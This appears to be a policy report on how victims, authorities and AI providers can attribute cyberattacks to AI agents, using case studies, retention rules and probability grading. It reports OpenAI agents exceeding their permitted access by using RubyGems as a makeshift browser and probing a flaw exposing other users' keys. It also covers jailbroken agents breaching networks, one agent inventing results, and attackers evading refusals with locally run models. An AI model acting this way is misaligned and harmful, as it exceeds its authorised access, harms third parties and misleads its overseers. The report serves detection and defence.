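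One of Clark's four arguments that the intruder was an AI agent is that it used what it had just found. For example, it read a password in a file and used it in the next database commands. A second is a comment in Chinese, meaning "See what else we can do", placed above a search for credentials. A third is the form of the commands, which printed a line of dashes between results and cut long output short. This would help a model that reads everything as one block of text and can hold only so much. Clark does not rest the case on speed, because sophisticated scripts are also fast and run many sessions at once.

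The fourth argument, that the intruder guessed the contents of a database it knew nothing about, is less convincing. The intruder copied tables with names typical of AI software, including one called "credential", but it had listed the database's tables eight seconds earlier and could have read the names there. Choosing tables from that list would still be adaptation, but a script that looks for promising names could do the same.

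The timings are also less clear than the conclusion. Clark describes the commands as arriving both every ten seconds and at "sub-second" intervals, but the five blocks of commands with published times are between 8 and 22 seconds apart. That is slow for a script but about what one would expect from a model that reads each result before writing the next command. Clark also takes the sessions' use of six internet addresses as evidence that the intruder was not a person. However, the intruder was using a Cloudflare service that changes addresses automatically, and a person could use it too.

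The best alternative explanation is a person pasting commands from a chatbot, which would produce the same dashes and trimmed output. That person would have to work very quickly to keep up this pace for two minutes, so an agent is more likely. Either way, the attack would be AI-enabled under the any-use test. Sysdig's evidence does not identify a model, and a comment in Chinese is weak evidence of the operator's nationality or the model's origin.

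An agent may carry out only part of an attack. Sysdig investigated a ransomware attack from late June 2026 by an intruder it calls JadePuffer. An agent handled much of the work, from scouting to the ransom note, but CyberScoop reports that it did not carry out every step. An incident report should therefore name the stages that showed signs of an agent.

### RubyGems, May 2026

RubyGems is a public registry of software packages for the programming language Ruby. On 11 and 12 May 2026, agents that outside researchers later linked to OpenAI uploaded more than 2,000 packages to it. RubyGems staff noticed at once and stopped new sign-ups on 12 May, calling the traffic an ongoing denial-of-service attack (an attempt to overwhelm a service). They reopened sign-ups four days later, after removing more than 500 packages.

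Nobody in charge of the response publicly identified an AI agent at that point. The headline of the newsletter Risky Bulletin's report, *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff*, named people as the target. Other observers found the attack odd. The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026) quoted the security company Socket, which found the packages "repetitive, noisy, and unusually self-contained". The packages copied pages from British local councils' websites and stored them in the registry, although anyone could already read those pages. Taking public data this way fits the pattern of routes that no person would choose, but at the time it only made the motive unclear.

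Four months later, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) linked the attack to OpenAI in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*. They had no access to OpenAI's records and worked from the public packages. AI-text detection software rated the samples they tested as entirely AI-generated. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, 15 listed "oai" as the author, and one listed a contact address beginning "openai".

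The researchers also compared the packages with the activity of agents that had taken over a German wiki the same month and used it to share answers. *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that packages uploaded in June targeted 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. Across the campaign, 1,397 packages mentioned a web-retrieval service that the wiki agents had used heavily. OpenAI has confirmed that the wiki agents were its own (Willison, 2026).

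This evidence varies in strength. The text detector could show at most that a model wrote the packages, and anyone can put "oai" in a name to mislead investigators. Willison finds the similarity to the wiki agents most convincing, and it is much harder to fake, since an impostor would have needed to know which files those agents were looking for. But only the June packages sought the same files. The May packages sought similar files, so the case for them depended more on shared methods and names.

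OpenAI's response largely settled who was responsible. *Researchers link another hacking campaign to OpenAI agents* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that the company told the Wall Street Journal its agents had used RubyGems as a makeshift browser to collect public data, because they were not supposed to have web access. The researchers' more serious allegation is that the agents tried at least six times to exploit an unknown flaw that could expose other users' access keys. RubyGems said it had found no evidence that anyone had succeeded, but the researchers could not rule out a successful attempt. OpenAI was still investigating their report on 15 September, according to *OpenAI Investigates Report Linking AI Agents to RubyGems Attack* (Kovacs, 2026).

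If RubyGems had filed an incident report in May, "automated, AI involvement unknown" would have been a fair answer. The final report under NIS2 or DORA would have been due about a month later, long before anyone published the link to OpenAI. Outsiders could investigate only because the packages were public. Most victims' evidence is private, so a similar discovery would require someone to compare reports from different organisations and reopen old ones. The case also belongs in the separate category for intrusions that nobody ordered, but RubyGems could not have established that from its own logs.

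### Activity that no report describes

Internet scans can detect the use of an attack tool without relying on victims to notice it. In November 2026, Censys, which runs such scans, found more activity involving ARTEX, one of the agent frameworks named in CISA's alert, than had been reported. Victims may have missed attacks, recognised them without reporting them, or filed reports that did not mention the tool.

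Scans can find a server where someone has installed an attack tool, but they cannot show whether its owner broke into anything, and security testers also install such tools. Scan results therefore cannot be used as a count of attacks. They are more useful to a victim whose logs contain the address of a server that a scan identified, because the victim then has a reason to suspect an AI agent regardless of the intruder's pace or style.

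### From an agent to a model

Even a victim who is fairly sure an agent was responsible can rarely name the model. Agents mostly use ordinary programs. In one attack that Pasquini and colleagues recorded in full, every request came from curl, a standard data-transfer tool equally common in human-written scripts. A shortened credential or a characteristic time limit may identify the harness, but many harnesses can run models from several companies.

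The choice of commands may contain more information. Pasquini and colleagues describe a system, Trace, that identified the right family of models in 98% of sessions using only the commands agents ran on a decoy server. It chose among seven models in one scenario, and the test sessions were of the same kind as its training sessions. To work on a real intrusion, such a system would need examples from every plausible model, including altered copies of open-weight ones, and a way to report that none of them match. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identifies the model behind a browsing agent, but it assumes that the visitor is an agent, which a victim would have to establish first.

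The RubyGems evidence had the same limit. The names and shared files pointed to a company, and the company could confirm the link, but neither the evidence nor the confirmation showed which of its models had written the packages. Most victims can determine from their own logs, at most, that the attacker was probably an agent, but not which model it used.

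## Records held by AI companies and attackers, and how reports can reach them

Victims' logs rarely identify a model, but the attacker's computer may still hold the prompts and the model's replies. If a provider ran the model, the provider may hold them too. The fullest accounts of AI agents breaking into networks come from one of these two sources.

### Records on attackers' machines

Coding agents such as Claude Code, Codex and Cursor leave logs of their users' prompts on the computers where they run. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses logs that Talos, the security research team at the network company Cisco, gathered from attackers' machines. Some attackers had used AI to write malicious software, some to run bigger criminal campaigns, and many to search for software flaws. The models' safety restrictions rarely stopped them. The results depended heavily on the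 attackers' own skill. Novices ended up with crude tools that they could not improve, while experts built sophisticated ones.

A prompt log records what the attacker asked for and what the model contributed, so it can prove AI involvement that a victim's evidence only suggests. It is weaker evidence of intent, because an honest researcher's prompts can look the same as a criminal's. Many of the people searching for flaws were after bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay for reports of security problems.

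Attackers sometimes publish their records by accident. In November 2026 Malbear Labs, a security research group, reported finding an intruder's working folder during a routine search for folders left open on the internet. It held more than 70 transcripts of an AI agent's sessions, along with reports the agent wrote for its operator. Mascellino (2026), in *Jailbroken AI Agent Ran Two-Week Attack on European Telecom*, explains that the agent ran on the model DeepSeek Flash and spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications provider and 13 organisations that the provider hosted. Malbear calls the campaign Operation Snowball.

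In the intrusion that Sysdig studied, investigators could not fully rule out that a person was pasting commands from a chatbot. In the Snowball case, the transcripts rule this out. The operator chose a range of addresses, put three machines off-limits and asked about the agent's list of flaws, but otherwise wrote little more than "Go on" and "Stop". When the victim's security software blocked the agent, it tried another approach without instructions. The agent's claims about its success are less reliable. It reported reaching millions of patient records, but Mascellino notes that Malbear's account does not state whether anyone checked this with the victims, or whether the agent got into all 13 organisations.

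SOCRadar, a security company, published two analyses of an operator it calls BabidiGhost. The first drew on a server whose home folder the operator had left open. According to ThreatRoundup's *A Jailbroken AI Agent Did the Hacking for an Attacker Who Couldn’t*, SOCRadar recovered 1,801 plain-language orders to an AI agent and 5,779 requests from the agent to its model, all from nine days in November. SOCRadar examined 14 of the agent's more than 50 targets in depth and found that the agent had breached two and partly breached three. Activity on that server stopped on 14 November, when the agent lost its access key to the model, and the operation seemed to be over.

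The second server, which ran the agent, held records from 16 October to 25 November, so the operator was still giving orders 11 days after the key stopped working. SOCRadar's *BabidiGhost Metabase Takeovers* (2026) counts 1,093 hijacked servers, all running Metabase, a tool for viewing company data. ThreatRoundup's *One Man, One Jailbroken AI Agent, 1,093 Hijacked Metabase Servers* adds that the agent tried 19,979 servers and invented results at least once, so SOCRadar counted only damage that other evidence supported. The agent's recorded model use cost about $27, too little on its own to draw a provider's attention.

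In a third case from November, the records show which tasks the attacker gave to each model. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes an operator in Taiwan who used 12 AI agents against hundreds of organisations in eleven countries and stole medical and personal data from victims that included universities and emergency services. Commercial models helped to build the infrastructure but refused every request to find or exploit flaws. The operator then switched to models running on local hardware with their refusals removed, but these made many mistakes. Providers' logs could contain the building work and the refused requests. No provider could have reconstructed the attack, however, because the prompts that directed it existed only on the operator's machines.

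These cases are a poor sample of attackers, because researchers often find such records only when the attacker is careless. Breached.company reports that Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, discovered another DeepSeek-based operation in 2026 because the agent had accidentally exposed its operator's files online. The cases also cannot give a general refusal rate, because the number of refusals varied so widely. BabidiGhost's records contain 41 refusals, Snowball's none, and BOSSAI's a great many.

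Attackers' records can still help particular victims. CloudSEK used file dates, command history and agent transcripts to date one operation to 10–28 July 2026, so any organisation on the target list can tell which of its own logs to search. Infrastructure can also provide a lead. *Microsoft links ISP intrusion to CyberStrikeAI console* (Daws, 2026) reports that Microsoft linked an intrusion at an internet service provider to a server running CyberStrikeAI, an AI tool for security testing. Such a link is a good reason to look for an agent, but only session records can show which steps the tool performed.

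### Anthropic's 832 banned accounts

A provider's records also cover careful attackers, but contain little about what happens to the victims. Anthropic's study of banned accounts is the largest body of evidence of this kind. Guru and colleagues explain that automated safeguards and human investigators identified the accounts. The team then summarized each account's activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and gave the account a risk score.

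The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues concede that better detection may explain part of the increase. The risk scores also draw on Anthropic's safety classifiers, programs that flag suspicious use, so changing the classifiers could change the scores even if attackers' behavior stayed the same.

Other figures suggest that behaviour did change. Looking up accounts on a target's systems became 8.9% more common and automated data theft 6.2% more common, while developing malware and other capabilities fell by 12% and phishing by 8.6%. The typical account used 16 techniques in both halves, which suggests that investigators had not simply started writing fuller summaries. The shift towards work inside victims' networks is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

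The score does not measure harm, so an account that produced working malware could score highly even if Anthropic knew of no victim. Incident reports could show which of these accounts were used to harm someone.

### GTG-1002 and its critics

Anthropic detected the GTG-1002 espionage campaign in mid-September 2025. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a ten-day investigation in which the company closed the attackers' accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. The attackers had targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

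Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, based on the pace and pattern of requests, which peaked at several a second. Claude also took in far more data than it wrote out, which suggests that it was sorting stolen material rather than explaining things to a person. In one example, Claude worked on an exploit for one to four hours, and the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the result. A victim could not have made this estimate because it would have seen only the commands that reached its network.

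Anthropic's published account of the campaign contained no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that it gave defenders nothing to act on and that existing products already detect the tools it described. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* said that organisations could not check whether they had been victims too. Jen Easterly, a former director of CISA, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but said outsiders still did not know which tasks AI had actually accelerated or how often people had to step in.

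Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, replied that the company had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others that have information-sharing agreements with it. He told CyberScoop, in *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, that Anthropic did not want to make the indicators public. He also confirmed that people had built the framework around Claude, called this the hardest part, and estimated that the campaign would have needed a team of about ten without Claude.

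Klein's reply answers the charge that Anthropic kept the evidence to itself, but a small company with no sharing agreement still had no indicators to search for. Keeping the indicators private also gave little protection, because the attackers knew they had been found once Anthropic closed their accounts, and a list of addresses need not reveal how Anthropic had found them. The 80 to 90% figure is harder to check, because private recipients of the indicators could confirm an intrusion, but only someone with access to Anthropic's logs could confirm how much of it Claude had done.

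Later disclosures gave outsiders more information to check. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) includes indicators for a Russian espionage case in which attackers hijacked hotel Wi-Fi to reach their targets. Microsoft had described the same method two months earlier, so readers could compare accounts from two companies with different records.

### From a victim's report to an account

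In the GTG-1002 case, the provider informed the victims. Information sent from victims to providers could uncover misuse that a provider has missed. Like HONESTCUE's prompts, each task that the GTG-1002 attackers gave Claude appeared legitimate on its own, according to Anthropic.

A provider can search its records for traces of an attack because an agent has to send the result of each command to its model to choose its next step. If the provider runs the model, private details of the victim's network, including the names of machines and user accounts, pass through the provider's servers. The victim has the same details in its own logs.

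An authority that receives an incident report could extract any details that an AI provider can search for and send them to the provider with the incident number and the dates of the attack.

| Item in the victim's report | Where a provider might find it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Access key found in malware | Account records | The key may be stolen |
| Private names of machines, users or databases | Command results that the agent sent to the model | The victim's own staff may have pasted them into a chatbot |
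| Username or table name that never existed | The model's replies | A common-sounding name may appear by chance |
| Script or unusual comment | The model's replies | The attacker may have edited or downloaded it |
| Internet address | Login and connection records | Attackers use proxies that many people share |
| Times of commands | Times of the model's replies | Many accounts are active at any moment |

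The provider would search its logs and grade its confidence in any match. An overlap in addresses or times is enough only for "suspected", because many innocent users would share it. A distinctive script that appears in both sets of records could justify "probable". "Confirmed" would require private details from the victim's network to appear in the account during the intrusion, in the same order as in the victim's logs. If the provider has deleted the relevant logs, the authority should record the grade as "unknown", not "no match".

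After a match, the provider would close the account or revoke the key, preserve the records and look for other targets in the same sessions. It would then send the authority the model's name and version, the stages of the attack in which it was used, the dates and the grade. The authority would add these details to the incident record and pass them to the victim for its next staged report.

### A worked example

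Suppose an intruder enters the network of a Belgian medical laboratory at 02:14 on day 0. The laboratory discovers the intrusion on day 9 and files its fuller notification under NIS2 on day 12. The notification lists the intruder's internet address, the name of a backup server ("lab-bkp-07"), the times of 31 commands, and a failed login as "svc_labsync", an account that never existed. On day 13 the authority sends these items to the main model providers.

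One provider finds 212 accounts that used the same internet address. The address belongs to a commercial proxy service, so it can't identify the attacker's account on its own. The server's name appears in only three accounts. In two of them, it first appears on days 9 and 10. Those accounts belong to the laboratory's IT manager and the investigators it hired, who had pasted logs into a chatbot to ask what they meant. In the third account, the name appears at 02:16 on day 0.

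The third account also contains a model reply from 02:31:07 that includes the username "svc_labsync". The laboratory's log shows the failed login two seconds later. Of the 31 commands, 29 appear in the account in the same order, and the operator may have typed the other two by hand. The provider grades the match "confirmed".

The account belongs to a Portuguese design company that knew nothing about the attack. Someone had stolen its access key. The provider revokes the key and warns the company. The provider also finds the private machine names of two more organisations in the same sessions, so the authority can now alert them. The laboratory receives the answer on day 16 and includes it in its final report, due around day 42. Nobody yet knows who used the stolen key, so the report should leave that question open.

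An authority also needs a way to check an answer of "no match", since a provider might deny a match to avoid bad publicity or a lawsuit. The authority could open an ordinary account, mention an invented server name in a harmless session, and include that name in a later request to the provider. If the provider failed to find it, its other negative answers would deserve less trust.

### Logs that disappear before the request arrives

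If the laboratory had discovered the intrusion on day 31, the provider might already have deleted the relevant records. A provider's deletion period starts when the attacker uses the model, which can be well before the victim discovers the attack and the reporting deadline starts to run.

| Service | Prompts and replies kept | Kept longer | Exemptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable and Mythos models | 30 days | Up to 2 years if safety systems flag them | Only with Anthropic's express authorisation |
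| Other Claude models, through the API | Not by default | Up to 2 years if safety systems flag them | Zero retention by agreement |
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days | If the law or protection from harm requires it | Zero retention for approved customers |

The entries for Claude come from Anthropic's *API and data retention*. Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization’s data?* gives a slightly different rule for the API (the connection through which other software uses a model), under which the company deletes prompts and replies within 30 days. It also states that Anthropic keeps the safety scores of flagged conversations for up to seven years. By default, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs, which may include prompts and replies, for up to 30 days. Google's published policy for its Gemini API gave a period of 55 days in 2025.

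A provider therefore keeps records longest for accounts it has already flagged. Records of misuse it missed, where a victim's report would be most useful, can be deleted within a month. Claude's guaranteed 30-day retention covers Fable and Mythos, but between December 2025 and August 2026 Anthropic found malicious cyber activity only on Haiku, Sonnet and Opus.

AI providers normally delete unflagged prompts after 30 days, so a provider can search them only if an authority forwards the incident details early. Under NIS2, the authority would have to do so when it receives the 72-hour notification, because the final report comes a month later. HIPAA gives a hospital up to 60 days after discovery to report a breach, by which time the prompts would normally be gone.

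Under the US Stored Communications Act, a government body can require a communications provider to preserve records for 90 days, and then for another 90, while it seeks a court order. EU rules on electronic evidence that took effect in August 2026 let judicial authorities order a service provider to preserve data for 60 days, with a possible extension of 30. Both laws apply only to records that still exist, and it is unsettled how far the US law covers AI models.

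### Customers whose prompts nobody keeps

Some businesses have zero data retention, an arrangement under which the AI provider does not store their prompts or the model's replies. A law firm or hospital, for example, may not be allowed to leave confidential material with another company. But if an attacker steals one of these businesses' API keys, the provider might not store the attacker's prompts or the replies either.

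Anthropic and OpenAI take different approaches to data retention, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Anthropic requires 30-day retention for its strongest models. On its other models, it keeps safety classifier results even for customers with zero retention, and it may keep flagged conversations. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a system that looks for misuse across a customer's related sessions. OpenAI's staff would see only the type and severity of an alert, not the content of the sessions.

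A victim's request could still reach such a customer, because OpenAI's system lets the customer investigate alerts in its own records and choose whether to share them. That would work well if someone had stolen the customer's key, but badly if the customer were the attacker. In principle, the automated system could also search for a victim's server names, but OpenAI describes using it only for OpenAI's own safety checks.

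Attackers may also reach a model through a company other than its developer. Amazon and Google offer Claude models on their clouds, and where they run the service, any retained data stays with them. An authority would have to send its request to the cloud company, since Anthropic would have nothing to search. In 2025, Microsoft let some customers of its Azure OpenAI service ask to be exempted from having their prompts stored and reviewed by humans.

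### Stolen keys, resellers and security testers

The Portuguese company in the example has real counterparts. According to Anthropic, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters stole AI access keys during several intrusions and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations, including a French retail chain, which they compromised. A search based on the retailer's report would have led to the key's owner, another victim, rather than to the attacker. That would still be useful, because the owner needs to learn of the theft.

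Attackers can also spread their work across many keys. Trend Micro's *One Man, One AI, One Fake Persona* describes a Russian-speaking fraudster whose AI assistant rotated stolen Gemini keys. Rapid7 found a criminal market that sells stolen AI accounts and hijacked keys alongside ready-made deployments of open-weight models. When an attacker uses many keys, a search may produce several partial matches, each with a few commands, which the provider has to join by time and shared names. If the attacker bought access through a reseller, the provider's records may end at the reseller's account, and only the reseller can identify its customer.

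Hired security testers can be mistaken for attackers, because their sessions contain the same commands as an intrusion. Anthropic lets defenders apply for verification so that they can do work its safeguards might otherwise block, but verification cannot show that a particular target agreed to a test. A victim's report can help, because the victim knows whether it hired anyone. A request to a provider should therefore state that the victim has checked for authorised tests, including any ordered by a parent company or supplier. Some criminals also do paid security testing. One member of the ShinyHunters group claimed to have collected bug bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the same person had hacked and extorted.

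When an attacker runs an open-weight model on private hardware, as the BOSSAI operator did, no AI company has logs of its use. Investigators then have to recover the attacker's machine, which usually requires a police seizure or the kind of carelessness that exposed BabidiGhost. If a company hosts the model, it may have logs even if another company developed the model. BabidiGhost's agent used a DeepSeek model through an access key, so some provider had an account for it. An American or European authority may still have trouble getting an answer from a provider in China.

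### What privacy law allows

IP addresses and account details can be personal data under the GDPR. An AI company can normally search its own logs for misuse on the basis of its legitimate interest in security, which the GDPR's preamble recognises. Sharing the results is harder, because the law restricts who may handle data about criminal offences. The company can avoid most of this problem by giving only the model, the dates and the stages of the attack. If the police need the account holder's name, they can obtain it through a legal order.

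In the United States, the Stored Communications Act generally bars communications providers from voluntarily disclosing the contents of customers' messages. Exceptions include disclosures to protect the provider's rights or property and disclosures in emergencies that threaten death or serious injury. Lawyers can dispute whether a conversation with an AI model counts as a message under the act. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that share technical signs of an attack, provided they remove personal information unrelated to the threat. Congress let that law lapse in October 2025 and then revived it for short periods, so companies should check that it is in force before relying on it.

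The victim has privacy interests too. A list of its internal server names would help another attacker, and the authority would be sending it to several companies, of which at most a few could have a match. The authority could send fingerprints of the names instead, but a provider would then have to compute a fingerprint for every word in its logs, and would miss any name the attacker had shortened. A simpler precaution is to send two or three distinctive names and hold back the rest until a provider finds a match.

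Quick preservation requests based on victims' reports would put far less information at risk than requiring every provider to keep all prompts for a year. The year-long requirement would catch more attackers, because fewer prompts would be deleted before anyone requested them. But it would also create a store of medical questions, legal drafts and company secrets from a very large number of innocent users, and that store would attract thieves.

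### Channels for sharing

CISA's AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook, published in January 2025, explains how AI companies and other organisations can voluntarily share information about incidents and flaws, with checklists of what to include. It concentrates on the security of AI systems, so it is easier to use for a company whose model has been poisoned than for a hospital trying to find out which model an attacker used. CISA already receives incident reports and works with AI companies, so it is the natural US body to send details from victims' reports to those companies.

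In July 2025 the White House's AI Action Plan proposed an AI information sharing and analysis centre, led by the Department of Homeland Security. Similar centres exist for banking, health and other industries, and their members exchange warnings and indicators of compromise. One for AI could distribute evidence such as the GTG-1002 indicators to organisations that have no private agreement with Anthropic. To support searches of model providers' records as well, it would need the providers as members and a rule on how quickly they must reply. Separate laws determine whether developers must report misuse.

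AI companies also share information through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. In March 2025, the forum announced an agreement for its members to exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities. This helps when an attacker banned by one company moves to another, or tries several models in turn, as the BOSSAI operator did. But the forum receives no incident reports from hospitals or banks, and it can do little about models from non-member companies.

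An authority could try the search before a new centre is set up. It could agree a contact point and a reply time with a few of the largest providers, and start with reports that include a private machine name and an intrusion less than 30 days old. Those searches would affect the fewest innocent users and have the best chance of finding records that still exist. In Europe, national response teams could do the same with NIS2 notifications, ideally through one shared request so that providers don't have to deal with 27 different procedures.

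## Weighing the signals and counting AI-enabled attacks

Most victims will never get a match from a model provider or recover the attacker's machine. They have to judge from weaker signals, such as the style of a script or the pace of commands, which also turn up in attacks without AI. The value of a signal depends on how much more often it appears in AI-enabled attacks than in others, and on how common AI-enabled attacks are.

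### From a signal to a probability

Suppose investigators find tutorial-like comments in an attacker's script. Suppose also, using invented figures, that 20% of attacks are AI-enabled and that such comments appear in 60% of those attacks and 10% of others. Out of 1,000 attacks, 200 are AI-enabled, and 120 of those have the comments. Of the other 800 attacks, 80 have them. The comments therefore appear in 200 attacks, 120 of which are AI-enabled, so the chance that this attack was AI-enabled is 60%.

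The same calculation is quicker with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. A 20% chance equals odds of 0.25. The likelihood ratio of the comments is 60% divided by 10%, or 6.

Odds after the signal = odds before the signal × likelihood ratio

Here the odds are 0.25 × 6 = 1.5, or a 60% chance. A missing signal is also evidence. The comments are absent from 40% of AI-enabled attacks and 90% of others, a ratio of 0.44, so finding a script without them lowers the chance from 20% to 10%.

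The chance that an attack used AI depends partly on the starting share, which analysts call the prior. With the same comments, the chance is 24% if the prior is 5% and 86% if the prior is 50%. A common mistake is to ignore the prior and conclude that if only 10% of other attacks have the comments, the chance of AI must be 90%. The prior should come from similar attacks, since AI is probably much more common in fraud by cloned voice than in theft by a dishonest employee. If nobody knows the prior, an investigator can calculate the result for a low and a high guess and report both.

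Nobody has measured likelihood ratios on a representative set of real intrusions. For code, a detector of AI-written code built by Xu and colleagues gives a rough estimate. Its 48% detection rate and 1% false-alarm rate give a ratio of 48, which would raise a 20% prior probability that AI wrote a file to 92%. If the false-alarm rate on malware were 10%, the ratio would fall to 4.8 and the resulting probability to 55%. Both results concern only whether AI wrote the file, which the attacker may have downloaded.

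An authority could estimate these ratios more accurately by keeping a set of thoroughly investigated attacks and recording which signals each one showed. A small set can make a ratio look too high. If a signal appears in none of 20 attacks without AI, its measured ratio is infinite, but its true rate in such attacks could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). If the signal appears in 60% of AI-enabled attacks, its true ratio might then be only about 4.

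### Signals that share a cause

Suppose the script with tutorial-like comments also prints emoji, and that emoji have a likelihood ratio of 6 as well. Multiplying by 6 twice gives odds of 9, or a 90% chance of AI, but this calculation is wrong because the two signals aren't independent. A chatbot that adds the comments tends to add the emoji too. The signals would also appear together under the innocent explanation, because a downloaded tool that an honest programmer wrote with AI would contain both.

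The ratio for the emoji should be calculated only from scripts that already have the comments. If emoji appear in 90% of those scripts in AI-enabled attacks and 75% in other attacks, the ratio is 1.2. The odds that the attack was AI-enabled then rise from 1.5 to 1.8, and the chance from 60% to 64%.

Investigators rarely have figures for such combinations, so a cautious rule is to group signals that one event could explain and count only the strongest. In the intrusion that Sysdig attributed to an agent, the lines of dashes and the trimmed output would count once. In the RubyGems case, the "oai" in the package names and the "oai" in the author field would also count once, but the list of files that the packages looked for should be counted separately.

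### Confidence grades

An incident report works better with four grades than with a percentage, because a figure such as 64% looks more exact than the guesses it is based on. The cutoff between "suspected" and "probable" is a matter of choice, and 80% is reasonable.

| Grade | Typical evidence | Why the grade is no higher |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | A fluent message; rapid requests; office traffic to a model provider; no signals at all | The same things are common without AI |
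| Suspected | Tutorial-like comments in one script; a detector's score for a recording; a model's name in a log | One innocent explanation would account for it |
| Probable | A script made for this victim that still contains a chatbot's reply; commands that respond to new discoveries faster than a person could type; malware with an embedded prompt and access key | No record of a model working during the attack |
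| Confirmed | Logs of that malware exchanging data with the provider during the attack; an agent's transcripts from the attacker's machine; a provider's match on private details | This is the highest grade, though the model may still be unidentified |

An attack is classed as "confirmed" AI-enabled only if there is a record of AI being used in it. Weaker signals are not enough, however many there are. An attack with no signals is classed as "unknown", because an attacker who used a model only to plan the attack would leave the victim no evidence of the model's use.

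The evidence needed to move a case from "suspected" to "probable" depends on the prior. Investigators need a combined ratio of 16 to reach 80% from a prior of 20%, but only 4 from a prior of 50%. The same evidence could therefore be graded "suspected" one year and "probable" a few years later because more attackers use AI. An authority should publish the prior it recommends and ask for the signals as well as the grade, so that analysts can regrade old reports. It should not base next year's prior on this year's grades, because those grades already depend on the prior, and one set too high would inflate them and appear to be confirmed.

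### Correcting the count

Errors that are tolerable in a single case can badly distort a statistic. Suppose an authority receives 1,000 reports, of which 5% concern AI-enabled attacks, and flags every report that mentions tutorial-like comments. If it flags 30 of the 50 AI-enabled attacks and 95 of the 950 others, it has flagged 12.5% of reports, two and a half times the true share, and only 24% of those flags are correct.

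The flagged share also understates changes in the true share. If the true share doubled to 10%, the flagged share would rise only from 12.5% to 15%, because most flags would still be false alarms.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for this problem in 1978, for medical screening tests. It uses the test's sensitivity, which here is the share of AI-enabled attacks that the authority flags (60%), and its specificity, the share of other attacks that it leaves unflagged (90%). The flagged share is made up of correct flags and false alarms:

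Flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true share gives the correction:

True share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, the adjusted rate is (0.125 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.025 / 0.5 = 0.05, or 5%, which matches the true rate. The adjustment corrects the total but cannot show which of the 125 flags are right.

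It also depends heavily on knowing the error rates. If the authority believed the specificity to be 95%, the same 12.5% flag rate would give a true share of about 14%. If it believed 87%, the result would be about −1%. The authority would notice the second error because a share can't be negative, but it could easily miss the first because 14% is plausible.

Error rates also drift as models change. Suppose the true share of AI-enabled attacks stays at 5%, but honest programmers adopt AI assistants so widely that tutorial-like comments appear in 20% of attacks without AI. The flagged share rises to 22%. An authority still using the old specificity would estimate the true share at 24% and wrongly report a nearly fivefold increase.

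The correction also increases sampling error. With 1,000 reports, the 12.5% has a margin of about 2 percentage points either way. The correction divides by 0.5, which doubles the margin, so the true share could be anywhere from about 1% to 9%. The margin widens further as sensitivity and specificity get closer to adding up to 100%. They nearly do for a detector that labels almost every file AI-written, so its corrected estimate would be almost uninformative.

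An authority could keep the error rates current by investigating a random sample of reports in depth each year, including unflagged ones. Even a deep investigation misses most AI use that happened only on the attacker's side, so the corrected figure would be the share of attacks with detectable AI involvement. Reports in which nobody looked for AI need a separate count, because counting them as negatives would lower the flagged share in a way the formula does not correct for.

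### Why the published figures disagree

Security companies' figures for 2026 seem hard to reconcile. Unit 42 found only 12 of 405 AI-related malware samples on customers' machines. According to IBM's *One in Four Malicious Breaches are AI-Enabled* (2026), a quarter of malicious breaches were AI-enabled, up 56% in a year. CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026) reports an 89% rise in attacks by "AI-enabled adversaries". Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026), its latest yearly Data Breach Investigations Report, analyses attackers' use of AI but doesn't estimate what share of breaches involved it.

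| Company | What it counted | Who judged the AI use | Evidence | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 | Malware samples with any link to AI | Its own analysts | Collected files, checked against customers' machines | December 2024 to June 2025 |
| IBM | Malicious breaches at 602 organisations | The victims | Their answers to researchers | March 2025 to February 2026 |
| CrowdStrike | Attacks by groups that use AI | Its own analysts | Customers' security data and research on each group | 2025 compared with 2024 |
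| Verizon | Techniques for which 793 banned users sought Claude's help | Anthropic | Records of Claude's use | March 2025 to February 2026 |

Unit 42 deliberately used broad criteria. It included any sample in which AI was a working part, a feature of the delivery or only part of the branding, so a cryptocurrency miner could qualify by having "ChatGPT" in its filename. Most of the samples that never reached a customer were research demonstrations, security teams' tests or ordinary malware with AI branding. Some ransomware demonstrations included a Bitcoin payment address from which nobody can recover the money.

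Even the 12 samples on customers' machines are not all clear cases of AI use. Most belong to FunkSec, a ransomware family that several research teams believe was partly written by a language model. Unit 42 adds that FunkSec's makers produced seven versions in six days, which suggests AI use, but a person making small changes could also work that fast. Unit 42 included another of the 12, which posed as part of a Chinese antivirus product, because it arrived alongside AI-branded lures.

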